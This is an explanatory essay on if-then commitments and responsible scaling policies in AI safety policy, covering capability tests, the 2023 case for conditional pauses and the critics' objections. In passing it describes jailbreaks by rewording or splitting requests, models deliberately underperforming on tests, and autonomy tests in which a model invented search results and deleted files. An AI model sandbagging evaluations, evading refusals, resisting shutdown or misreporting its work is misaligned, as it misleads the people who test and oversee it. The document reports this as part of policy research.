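# The rise and fall of evaluation-based if-then commitments in AI safety policy

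## What an if-then commitment is

Governments and companies may have to decide what to do about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) before people agree on how large those dangers are. Some researchers expect AI systems within a few years that could help to cause a catastrophe, while others think such systems are very far off, if they ever come. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than 100 independent experts describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective measures, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

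One answer to this dilemma is an if-then commitment, a promise or rule of the form "if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays its work until they are". (A model is the trained system behind a product such as a chatbot.) *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, explained the idea in detail and credited the name to another paper. Karnofsky had helped to develop the idea itself in 2023. He disclosed in the primer that he is married to the president of Anthropic, an AI company with such a policy, and that through her he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI.

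People in the field disagree about whether "rise and fall" describes what happened to if-then commitments after 2023. Some consider the idea dead, while others, including people who helped develop it, credit it with lasting changes in how companies test their models and in the laws that followed.

An if-then commitment has three parts. The capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the developer must respond. The safeguards are the measures the developer must have ready by then. The delay applies if the safeguards are not ready, and it is the main constraint on the developer, who could otherwise find the dangerous ability, begin work on the safeguards and sell the model anyway. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early statement of the idea by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists two further components that a company needs to make the commitment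 work: a procedure for testing models in time and a way for outsiders to check that the company did what it promised.

### The weapons-advice example

Karnofsky's worked example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and even fewer also want to. A widely available model with an expert's knowledge would remove the knowledge barrier for anyone who wanted to try, since it could answer questions and look at pictures of the work at each step. Karnofsky presented the idea that remote advice would be enough as a hypothesis that researchers were still testing.

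The capability threshold in the example, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire", is the ability to interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, Karnofsky describes this person as having a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. He suggests that a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent. He leaves "catastrophically damaging" undefined, but points to the cost of the Covid-19 pandemic for scale. His follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), requires the model to advise as effectively as a human expert would. It sets the risk that would justify such a threshold at a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.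 This precision is meant to reduce disagreement between testers. Two honest testers could disagree about whether a model provides "meaningfully improved assistance", the phrase in OpenAI's policy at the time.

A model above the threshold requires two safeguards. First, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice. Companies already train models to refuse such requests, but users have found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get around this training. Jailbreaking has become harder since Karnofsky wrote, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into small steps.

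The other safeguard protects the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can retrain the model to undo its refusals, so making a chatbot jailbreak-proof does little good if its weights are easy to steal. The developer must therefore keep them secure enough that a terrorist or terrorist organisation would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Painter, speaking as METR's policy director in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, said that people often give triggering security requirements as the purpose of dangerous-capability tests. The same reasoning applies to companies that publish their weights for anyone to download. Karnofsky saw a case for forbidding publication above the threshold, but he wanted the large benefits of open models weighed against it.

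If the developer cannot provide these safeguards, it should not deploy the model or even store it. A developer that finishes training such a model is already storing it, so in practice the ban on storage would require it to pause development when the warning signs appear, before the model exists. METR's version of the example, from a year earlier, tied a different consequence to each failure. A developer that could not prevent misuse would have to stop anyone from using the model, including its own staff, while one that could not prevent theft would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security had improved.

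If-then commitments don't suit every risk. Karnofsky argued that if a safeguard is quick and cheap, a developer can adopt it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, so no condition is needed. Harms that build up over many small incidents are also a poor fit. If criminals began to use AI for large-scale fraud, banks would notice the early cases and spend more on detection. A pandemic started with an engineered pathogen would not allow this kind of learning, which is why the weapons case became the standard example.

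### Testing for the capability

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, and the condition in an if-then commitment is only as good as the evaluation behind it. Karnofsky began with an ideal experiment in which researchers would recruit people who fit the profile above, give them basic equipment, textbooks, a search engine and the model, and instruct them to make and release a weapon. A control group would have the same things except the model. Comparing the groups would show directly whether the model helped, but nobody can run the experiment because it involves making and releasing weapons.

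Researchers can approximate it by giving volunteers laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps of weapons production but use a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans. Such studies are slow and expensive. Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise novices by text message. This shows where in the process advice helps most and whether the feared kind of help works at all, though it reveals nothing about any existing model. Researchers can then use the transcripts to write questions for quicker tests. The cheapest tests are sets of questions about chemistry and biology, which a computer can often mark. When Karnofsky wrote, most evaluations were of this relatively simple kind.

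*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a later report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes a similar range of three approaches, each requiring more work than the last. A developer can compare a new model's scores with those of an older model already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer can test for a specific skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory procedures. If no bottleneck remains, it can simulate a large part of the attack with novices, some with the model and some without. In practice, developers may run these in parallel or in a different order.

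The easy tests can rule out a danger that would be expensive to test for directly. Anyone who can coach a novice through making a weapon can also answer textbook questions about biology, so a model that cannot answer the questions cannot do the coaching. But a model that passes may or may not be dangerous, since plenty of people can pass a biology examination and could not guide a stranger through months of laboratory work. Karnofsky wrote in his follow-up paper that easy tests were practical for the models of 2024, which did poorly on them, but that once models improve, such tests provide neither reassurance nor a clear sign of danger. Developers began to run into this problem in 2025.

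A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers drew out its full ability. A model may do badly with one set of instructions and well with another, or improve with extra training or better tools. The Frontier Model Forum also lists the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms. Conversely, a model may pass because it memorised the questions and answers from its training data.

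Karnofsky's remedy was to specify in advance a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapons case, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Success in a controlled setting would still not prove that the model was dangerous in the world. But developers would have no practical way left to find out, and Karnofsky thought they should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the model had crossed the threshold, and bring in the safeguards. Developers cannot decide from test results alone who should get the benefit of the doubt.

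Because evaluations are imprecise and take time, a commitment can also include a safety buffer, which requires a response once tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near, before it is clearly present. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, which Karnofsky quotes, the company would test its models at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method. The company aimed to set the warning threshold low enough that a model at the threshold would need a further sixfold increase to reach the level of real concern. A model that scored just under the threshold in one round of tests would pass it by the next, but should still be a 1.5-fold increase short of that level.

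The arithmetic holds only if dangerous abilities grow fairly steadily with effective compute and the tests detect them. A wide buffer also makes a developer pay for safeguards, or stop work, over models that pose no great risk. In 2023, METR said it wanted evaluations that would reliably catch early warnings without constant false alarms, but it was not sure that anyone could build them.

### Other kinds of rule

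Several other rules for AI resemble an if-then commitment, or compete with it. They differ mainly in what sets them off.

| Kind of rule | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | Evidence that a model has, or is near, a dangerous capability | Put set safeguards in place, and delay until they are ready |
| Compute threshold | The amount of computation used to train a model | Usually notify the authorities, test the model or accept closer scrutiny |
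| Transparency law | The developer falls within the scope of the law | Publish a safety policy, largely of its own design, and follow it |
| Liability | A model causes harm | Pay for the damage |
| Immediate pause | Nothing further; it applies from the start | Stop |

The compute threshold is the easiest of these to confuse with an if-then commitment, because it also has a condition and a consequence. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a 2023 US executive order set a reporting requirement at 10<sup>26</sup>. Computation is easy to count, and a developer can forecast it before training begins, but it is a poor guide to what a particular model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore recommends using it as an initial filter to select models for further evaluation,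 and choosing safeguards based on those evaluations.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, place capability thresholds between thresholds for computation and thresholds for risk itself. Other industries limit risk directly. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model nearly that reliably, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies base decisions mainly on capabilities and use risk estimates to help set the thresholds. They also point out that capability thresholds leave out other factors in the danger besides the model's ability to help with a weapon, such as how many people would misuse it and how well society has prepared. In their view, companies that consider only whether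 a capability could cause a catastrophe, and not how likely that is, may set their thresholds too strictly.

A transparency law can contain if-then commitments indirectly. California's SB 53, for instance, sets transparency requirements for AI developers' safety policies, which may include capability thresholds, but each company chooses most of what goes into its policy. Liability does not require a threshold. A developer that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to take care with every release, whatever the tests show, although paying afterwards is a weak remedy for a catastrophe that the developer could not afford to compensate. Liability, licensing and limits on data centre construction are all forms of direct regulation, meaning rules that bind developers at once without waiting for a test result.

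An if-then commitment lets development continue until a test gives a reason to stop, whereas an immediate pause halts development until someone shows that it is safe to go on. METR promoted if-then commitments but did not regard them as a good substitute for an immediate pause if the world could achieve one globally and reliably.

### Promises and laws

The same if-then commitment can appear in a company's policy or in a law, but who can enforce it differs. When a company makes the promise, it usually sets the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and keeps the power to rewrite the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says the company was "unilaterally adopting" its September 2023 policy. A company's main reason to keep such a promise is its reputation. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a later essay on Anthropic's policy, says the plan never relied on ironclad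 commitments. The hope was that a company would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it had publicly associated with safety. A law can let someone other than the company set the threshold and judge whether it has been crossed, and it also binds competitors that made no promise.

The main weakness of a voluntary commitment is competition. If careful developers stop and careless ones carry on, the careless ones will end up with the most capable models. Karnofsky therefore accepted that early voluntary commitments could contain an escape clause, which lets a company set its commitment aside if a rival that does not follow such rules is close to building more capable models. METR's suggested wording made the clause hard to use. The company would first have to exhaust other ways of reducing the risk, and then state openly to its employees, its board and the government that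 its work was no longer safe. A national law weakens the case for such a clause among domestic competitors, but does not address competition from developers abroad.

METR and Karnofsky wrote from the start that voluntary promises would not be enough. They saw the promises as a trial stage, in which companies would learn which tests and safeguards were practical before anyone wrote them into law. In September 2024, Karnofsky sketched a timetable with more voluntary commitments over the next one to two years, then growing emphasis on formal standards and outside audits, and regulation once the practices had matured, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", or about autumn 2026.

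## The 2023 argument for asking legislators for a conditional promise

In 2023, people who feared a catastrophe from advanced AI could try to persuade policymakers that it was already too dangerous and should be slowed down immediately. Or they could leave that question open and ask policymakers and companies to agree in advance on what would count as danger and what would follow if a test found it. The best-known advocates of this conditional promise were very worried about AI, but they chose it because they doubted that enough other people shared their fears to support an immediate restriction.

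Proposals to restrict AI development immediately, without waiting for test results, drew public attention before proposals for conditional restrictions did. In March 2023, *Pause giant AI experiments*, an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. In October, *Taking control* (2023) proposed a global ban on training any system with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A multinational institution would enforce the cap, and companies training systems somewhat below it would have to show positive evidence of safety.

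Some people who wanted AI to slow down had doubts about a pause. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, written in response to the letter, supported slowing AI development immediately but recommended asking companies for outside audits of each new generation of models rather than a pause, which is hard to enforce. It added that OpenAI was probably the only company able to train anything larger than GPT-4 within six months. A pause could let its rivals catch up, and OpenAI might then respond with an even larger training run than it had planned. On this view, the most important time to pause would come later, when the next model might be powerful enough to make humans obsolete. An early pause would be useful mainly if it helped people recognise that moment and stop for as long as they needed.

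### From a test to a political plan

*Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (Barnes, 2023) gave an early version of the argument for a conditional promise. Barnes, who worked at ARC Evals (later METR), reasoned that if someone builds a catastrophically dangerous system, it will probably be because they wrongly believe it is safe, or because they know it is risky but expect a competitor to do something dangerous anyway. A good enough test would correct the mistaken belief. If all developers had also agreed to act on the result, none would need to rush ahead for fear of the others.

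Barnes thought such an agreement might be easier to get than AI companies' behaviour suggested. People often disagree about what to do with AI because they make different predictions about it. Someone who doesn't expect dangerous abilities soon, or at all, gives up little by promising to respond to them. The political plan was to write a complete standard, get some friendly companies to sign up, and then ask government to make it mandatory. In her experience, people are happy to adopt work somebody else has already done.

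In September 2023, METR developed this into a proposal for companies. It addressed both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry and that developers had to build more advanced systems to understand the threats at all. With accurate tests, a conditional rule would halt development if dangerous abilities appeared and let it continue otherwise, so each group would get the outcome it wanted if its predictions were right. Karnofsky later made the same appeal to a policy audience, describing if-then commitments as preparation for AI's risks "without unnecessarily slowing" the technology.

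METR also expected that writing such a policy would improve companies' decisions. To write one, a company has to decide which abilities its present safeguards could not handle, what it would need to improve, and which tests to run first. A company that wants to keep building more capable models then has a reason to pay for better security and safety research, since it has promised not to proceed without them.

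### Advocates who would have preferred a pause

Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, a researcher whom METR credits with much of the idea's content, each made a further statement in October 2023. Karnofsky put the risk that misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) would end up running the world at between 10 and 90 percent, if companies built sufficiently advanced AI soon and with roughly the approach they were then taking. He thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that world-transforming AI would arrive within a few years, and he did not think adequate safeguards could be ready by then.

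Karnofsky said that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. Regulation would stop work worldwide on more capable general models, the algorithms behind them, and the chips most useful for training them. The pause would end once developers knew how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and resume before they went beyond that point. He thought it plausible that the world should spend decades either paused or moving ahead in small steps.

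Karnofsky hesitated because a campaign for this pause might produce a flawed one. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. Governments might ban large training runs but leave algorithms and chip production alone, so that progress would be extremely fast once the ban ended. Under a badly designed law, compliance might be effectively voluntary, so that careful people left the field while careless ones carried on. He still thought a US law against training runs larger than those of the day would probably be good if it had broad public support, even without international enforcement. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next administration was likely to revoke it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

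Karnofsky described three groups that would not join a coalition for an immediate pause. Some people found the risks far-fetched or distant. Others took the risks seriously but expected safety research to keep up, with help from more capable models. A third group considered the risks real but small, and cared more about the United States staying ahead of other countries. He believed all three should be able to support a pause under specified conditions. Agreeing on those conditions would not rule out pausing for other reasons, and people could revise the conditions once they accepted that they needed to prepare for a pause.

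Christiano also thought that pausing immediately would be safest in an ideal world. But he considered the risk at the time low enough that a company or country could defensibly continue if it had a good plan for detecting and responding to greater danger. He guessed, without using a model, that a very good policy, well implemented, could cut the risk about tenfold. He added that much risk would remain. The public could reasonably object to calling a private company "responsible" if it imposed a 1 percent chance of human extinction, and a pessimist might think that the risk of global catastrophe would exceed 10 percent even if every developer had a very good policy.

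Others argued that a later, conditional pause would be better even if an immediate one were politically possible. In a public debate in September 2023, one researcher reasoned that by the time of a later pause, safety researchers would have more capable models to study, and clearer evidence of danger would make people willing to pause for longer. A conditional rule would also not require anyone to give up something they were already doing. The researcher conceded that an unconditional pause was easier to explain, which matters a lot in a public campaign.

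### The case put to governments

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) made the political argument for triggers most directly. *Science* published the final version in May 2024, with 25 authors, including several of the field's most prominent researchers. The paper proposed policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Strict requirements apply if AI advances quickly and relax if progress slows. The aim was to prepare governments for sudden breakthroughs with policies that people could support without first agreeing on when those breakthroughs would come.

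Bengio and colleagues asked for much more than a promise to act later. They wanted regulators to require incident reports, whistleblower protection and access for outside auditors from the start of a model's development. They asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted the burden of proof to fall on developers, who would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep the risk within acceptable limits. Companies' own if-then commitments would fill the gap until regulation was complete.

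The heads of AI companies also took the idea to governments. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain on 1 November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why his company had adopted a conditional policy (Amodei 2023, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). He said that the computation behind AI was growing eightfold each year, which made general improvement predictable, but that nobody could predict when a model would acquire a particular skill, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon. He compared this to a car industry in which any new car might spontaneously develop a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. He concluded that companies needed to test often and to know in advance how they would respond. Amodei presented Anthropic's policy as a prototype for regulation and asked governments to turn the best parts of different companies' policies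 into testing and auditing regimes.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes a variant in which a developer whose model fails a set of evaluations pauses certain research, and other developers pause related work once notified. They resume only when they meet safety thresholds. This would reduce the advantage rivals gain when one company stops alone. The forum post *Safety standards* uses the term "safety standards" for both company promises and laws of this kind.

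### What had to be true

The plan could reduce the risk only if six things held:

1. People who doubt the danger and people who fear it can accept the same condition.
2. Tests can tell when a model meets the condition.
3. A model meets it early enough for someone to act.
4. The response is feasible.
5. Those who agreed to respond will do so.
6. Company practice will pass into law.

The advocates were most confident that sceptics and worriers could agree, since this was the plan's main attraction, but they were still guessing about politics. Barnes said people in AI safety disagreed about how hard it would be to get companies to accept standards. She thought proposing a standard any reasonable company ought to accept would teach them a lot, even if the attempt failed. *Have we already lost* (2026), a later reflection on the strategy as it stood in mid-2024, lists the same assumption that an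 immediate halt was infeasible, but that there might be enough political will for commitments that allowed a pause once the situation became truly dangerous.

People who agree on the principle can also disagree about where to set the threshold. Sceptics object less to a threshold close to demonstrated harm, but it leaves less time to respond. Worriers want the response to begin at early warning signs, when sceptics are least likely to find the evidence convincing.

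All the advocates had doubts about the tests. METR said the approach would appeal to both groups only if evaluations were "sufficiently accurate", which it did not take for granted. Barnes described her team's tests in early 2023, which examined whether a model could survive on its own by getting money, renting a server, copying itself there and avoiding being shut down. The researchers wrote a program that let a model run commands on a computer and delegate subtasks to new copies of itself, and then gave the model parts of the job. One model they tried was text-davinci-003, among the most capable then available to the public. In one task it sensibly searched a file for a term, got a blank result, and then wrote a summary of matches that did not exist. It also tended to delete all the files on its server.

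The result was clear, but the model was far below the threshold. Barnes explained that her team considered such models safe because they were incapable, not because they refused to do harm. She also described problems that would become more serious if regulators relied on the tests. A person often had to simulate the outside world, for instance by inventing the reply of someone the model tried to deceive, and often had to judge whether the model had succeeded. This made the tests expensive and subjective. She did not mind the expense, since a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training could afford a few percent for checking. She worried more about subjectivity, because a standard should not depend on whether the auditor likes the company.

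Bengio and colleagues stressed that a model's failure on a test could not reliably rule out a dangerous ability. They concluded that any decision based on a model being below a threshold needs a large safety margin.

The advocates differed more over timing. Christiano expected strong signs of dangerous abilities to appear before a catastrophe. He thought it well over 90 percent likely that models would reach the threshold for the next level of safeguards in Anthropic's first policy before an irreversible catastrophe occurred. Karnofsky was less sure that there would be time. He found it hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale, or a better way of using an existing model, would create a catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights would make this worse, since others could keep improving a model that had seemed safe when its developer tested it. Bengio and colleagues also noted that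 people often discover a model's abilities only after its release. As a partial answer, Barnes proposed testing saved copies of the unfinished model at short intervals during training.

Whether the response was feasible depended on the danger. Protecting a model from terrorists was a difficult but familiar security problem. METR thought adequate protection might need major advances in basic science if a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so quickly lead to a model that could. A policy might then have to require an indefinite pause. Christiano expected security against determined governments to be extremely difficult. Amodei said that even Anthropic's next level of safeguards would take research breakthroughs, because the released model would have to withhold dangerous weapons information from world experts trying to extract it.

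The advocates were asking for more than a sceptic might have noticed. A sceptic could agree to the promise assuming that a developer would fix any problem and carry on. But the advocates expected that there might be no fix for the most dangerous abilities, in which case the sceptic would have agreed to a stop of unknown length.

They recognised that companies might not comply voluntarily. Christiano's main concern was whether companies would adopt good policies and follow them. Karnofsky conceded in *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, also from 2023, that any plausible standard would be vague enough for companies to game, and that careless rivals were a serious risk. But he argued that even a weak standard can influence behaviour through bad publicity and unhappy employees, and that careless companies might struggle to attract staff and customers. The escape clause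 was part of METR's answer to careless rivals.

In a comment that Karnofsky quoted in his notes to the playbook, Carl Shulman explained why a few developers outside the rules would matter so much. If the effective computation used for AI grows fourfold each year, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's resources can create the same danger within two years. Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops could cut the use of those technologies by more than half without the remaining users making up the difference. In AI, a rule that covered most but not all developers would delay the danger only briefly, though Shulman thought even a few extra months could be valuable.

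The last step, from company practice to law, was central to the political case. METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and that outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies. Regulators could eventually hire people who had applied the policies, METR hoped. In October 2023, METR said it had designed the policies as a first step for companies, rather than for policymakers.

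Christiano said he would have had significant reservations about company policies if he had thought they made regulation harder. He believed they would help, but said he was no policy expert and was relying partly on his impression of what more experienced people thought. Karnofsky acknowledged the danger that governments would treat the policies as sufficient and either not regulate or simply copy them into law. If the public strongly supported regulation, he expected officials to treat industry's own rules as a minimum. Without that support, he thought getting conditional pauses into industry standards would be a major gain in itself. Critics rejected this reasoning that autumn.

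### A numerical example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the proposal could attract both sceptical and worried legislators, and how much it depends on the tests. Suppose a dangerous model without safeguards causes harm of 100, safeguards cost 10 and prevent all of it, and testing costs 0.5. A sceptical legislator thinks a new model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, while a worried one thinks the chance is 50 percent.

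An immediate rule requires safeguards for every model. The sceptic expects it to prevent 2 units of harm at a cost of 10, so he or she votes against it. The worried legislator expects it to prevent 50 units of harm at the same cost, a net gain of 40.

A conditional rule requires a test for every model but safeguards only for dangerous ones. If the test is perfect, the sceptic's expected cost is 0.5 for testing plus 0.2 for safeguards (2 percent of 10). The total of 0.7 is less than the expected benefit, which is still 2, so the sceptic now votes in favour. The worried legislator expects a cost of 5.5 and a benefit of 50, which is also better than under the immediate rule because they expect half of the models not to need safeguards. With these numbers, a legislator would support the conditional rule if they put the danger above about 0.6 percent, compared with 10 percent for the immediate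 rule.

Now let the tests make mistakes. They miss a share *m* of dangerous models and raise false alarms about a share *f* of harmless ones. For a legislator who puts the chance of danger at *p*, the expected net benefit of the conditional rule is

90*p*(1 − *m*) − 10*f*(1 − *p*) − 0.5.

The first term is the harm prevented minus the cost of the safeguards that prevent it, the second is the cost of unnecessary safeguards, and the third is the cost of testing.

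| Rule | Net benefit to the sceptic | Net benefit to the worried legislator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Immediate | −8 | 40 |
| Conditional, perfect tests | 1.3 | 44.5 |
| Conditional, tests miss 10% of dangers | 1.1 | 40 |
| Conditional, 10% misses and 11.4% false alarms | 0 | 39.4 |

Missed dangers eliminate the conditional rule's advantage for the worried legislator but barely affect the sceptic, who expects few dangers. If the false-alarm rate exceeds about 11 percent, the sceptic expects to lose from the conditional rule and would vote against it, preferring no rule at all. At that rate, about six out of seven alarms would be false by the sceptic's own estimate. The worried legislator would also do slightly better with the immediate rule, which gives a net gain of 40, compared with about 39.4 for the conditional rule.

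The two legislators also differ in how many late warnings they would accept. Suppose the tests make no mistakes, but some alarms come after the harm, so the developer pays for safeguards that no longer help. The worried legislator prefers the immediate rule once more than 9 percent of alarms are late, while the sceptic supports the conditional rule until 65 percent are.

The worried legislator's preference matters only if the immediate rule can pass. If that rule needs the sceptic's vote, it will fail, so a conditional rule with mediocre tests is worth far more to the worried legislator, as long as false alarms are rare enough to keep the sceptic's support. If worried legislators can win without the sceptic, or can persuade the sceptic that the danger is greater than 10 percent, they have much less reason to accept the risk of missed or late warnings. The 2023 argument therefore depended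 on a judgement about what legislators would support, as well as on the quality of the tests.

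## The objections of autumn 2023 and the replies

The main critics of if-then commitments in autumn 2023 were people who, like the advocates, feared a catastrophe from AI. They argued mostly on the internet forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, soon after METR and Anthropic published their texts in September. Anthropic's was then the only public company policy of this kind.

Anthropic had sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic had listed the safeguards an ASL-3 model would need but had not yet defined ASL-4, where many critics thought the most serious dangers began. It promised to define that level by the time it reached ASL-3.

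### Hubinger's defence and its condition

Evan Hubinger (2023) gave the fullest defence in *RSPs are pauses done right*. ("RSP" stands for responsible scaling policy, the name METR and Anthropic used.) Hubinger disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped to draft its policy. He distinguished between testing what a model could do if it tried and testing what it would try to do. He thought developers could already test reliably for abilities, with careful engineering and some extra training of the model, but nobody yet knew how to test reliably for intentions.

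Hubinger's plan worked around this gap. Companies would promise to stop at certain capabilities and resume only when they met set safety targets. While models were weak, showing that they were incapable of taking over would be enough. For stronger models, the policies would openly leave the required evidence unspecified, because nobody could say what would show that a model capable of taking over was safe. Governments would then turn the company policies into binding law. Hubinger hoped that by the time this evidence was needed, researchers would be able to check whether a developer understood how its model worked internally well enough to rule out hidden deception. Governments would make that check mandatory, and a company that failed it would have to stop scaling and work on understanding its models instead.

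The plan therefore depended on company policies becoming regulation. Hubinger wanted governments to impose them on every AI company, preferably in a stronger form. He favoured starting with companies because he had seen more progress there and thought governments were good at dealing with a reckless minority once most of an industry had accepted a standard. If governments did not act, the reckless companies would remain unregulated, and each company would decide for itself what its policy left unspecified. Hubinger offered this as one way things could go well, not as a prediction, and he was very worried that any of the steps could fail.

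### No acceptable level of risk

Siméon Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, compared the policies with practice in other dangerous industries. Campos had spent several months studying safety standards, especially nuclear ones, and was helping to write AI standards for European and international bodies. In standard risk management, an organisation first decides what likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. It then searches systematically for what could go wrong, estimates each risk and reduces it until it falls within the limit. The US nuclear regulator requires reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage rate of no more than once in 10,000 years.

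METR and Anthropic had started from capabilities instead. One of METR's example thresholds was a model that would let most people with a life-sciences degree develop a bioweapon about as well as specialists with doctorates could without AI. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable if the model helped only a tenth of those people, which nobody could answer without a limit on risk. Anthropic had also written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to persist on its own in the real world, which might mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If a model turned out to be able to, outsiders would not know whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

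Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Several estimates were above 1 percent, and the highest was 5 percent. Such an informal survey is weak evidence about the risk, and Campos proposed a better method, in which an independent body would choose a representative panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts to estimate the yearly chance of events such as theft by a particular state or a catastrophe through misuse. *Responsible Scaling*, in which the think tank IAPS compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, also recommended risk thresholds that outsiders could verify.

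In his reply to Campos, Hubinger largely conceded the point. He agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but said the real disagreement was about whether they would make better regulation easier to pass. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, answered more directly in Habryka and Greenblatt (2023), *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a written dialogue with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He thought testers could tell when another modest increase in scale would push the risk of an existential catastrophe above 1 percent, though 0.1 percent might be harder. If so, a capability threshold could serve as a rough limit on risk. Campos's panel could have checked this by estimating the risk from models that had passed their developers' tests.

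### A promise the company can rewrite

Habryka thought the policies mixed up a forecast of what a company expects to decide with a contract that binds it. If critics will treat every published plan as a contract, a company has good reason to leave out anything that might constrain it. He thought this was why Anthropic had put off ASL-4. Greenblatt, though more favourable, also described the policy as an IOU on the most important questions.

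In a discussion under Karnofsky's October post, Habryka added that even the finished parts could hardly force Anthropic to stop. He described the security requirements as a checklist that the company could complete whenever it chose, so he saw no realistic case in which they would stop it from continuing if it wanted to. Campos objected to the escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause", because he thought every company considers itself one of the good ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say they had to stay at the frontier to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral would say they were preventing a concentration of power. He also doubted that having to inform the government would deter anyone if the government was so inattentive that a company had to step in.

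Hubinger replied to Habryka that Anthropic had promised to have the security measures in place before it had an ASL-3 model, so it would have to pause if its models improved faster than its security. He accepted that this was a relatively weak commitment to pause. Another participant opened a prediction market on whether such a pause would ever happen. Hubinger defended the lack of an ASL-4 definition by arguing that any definition written in 2023 would be easy to game, since nobody yet had a good measure of how well a developer understood its model.

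Greenblatt thought it was mostly an advantage that publishing a policy makes it harder to retreat from. A written rule also gives employees something to cite when they object or report a breach. He expected Anthropic's staff, METR and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic from putting profit first, to hold the company to its commitments. Habryka was unimpressed by the trust because a large enough majority of shareholders could overrule it, and Anthropic had not disclosed how large that majority had to be.

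Greenblatt gave about a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would publish tests and some specific safeguards for ASL-4 within two years, assuming no model reached ASL-3 in that time. Habryka thought this estimate was roughly right but worried about the other 40 percent, in which the promise would have taken pressure off Anthropic and won it allies without being kept.

Campos also doubted that a weak first version would improve quickly, and asked for an example from any industry of standards rising steadily over five years. Aviation standards had risen over decades, in response to repeated crashes. Karnofsky answered that individual companies often revise their policies faster than an industry revises its standards. But a company can loosen its policy as quickly as it can tighten it, so better evidence would be what companies did when they were about to have to give something up to meet a requirement.

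### Trust, regulation and the name

Akash Wasil, who worked on AI policy, feared that policymakers would get too favourable an impression. Defenders tended to describe a good policy, with named tests and set consequences, while the existing one left the most important safeguards for later. He also pointed out that political feasibility depends partly on what influential groups say, so METR and Anthropic would make a moratorium less feasible if they called it unrealistic. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, he warned that governments had limited attention and that the British government wanted something substantial to show its voters, so a weak measure might use up the opportunity for a strong one.

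Habryka worried that if critics waited until a policy had clearly failed, too many careers might depend on good relations with AI companies for anyone to withdraw support effectively. He said most people working on AI safety were already employed by these companies.

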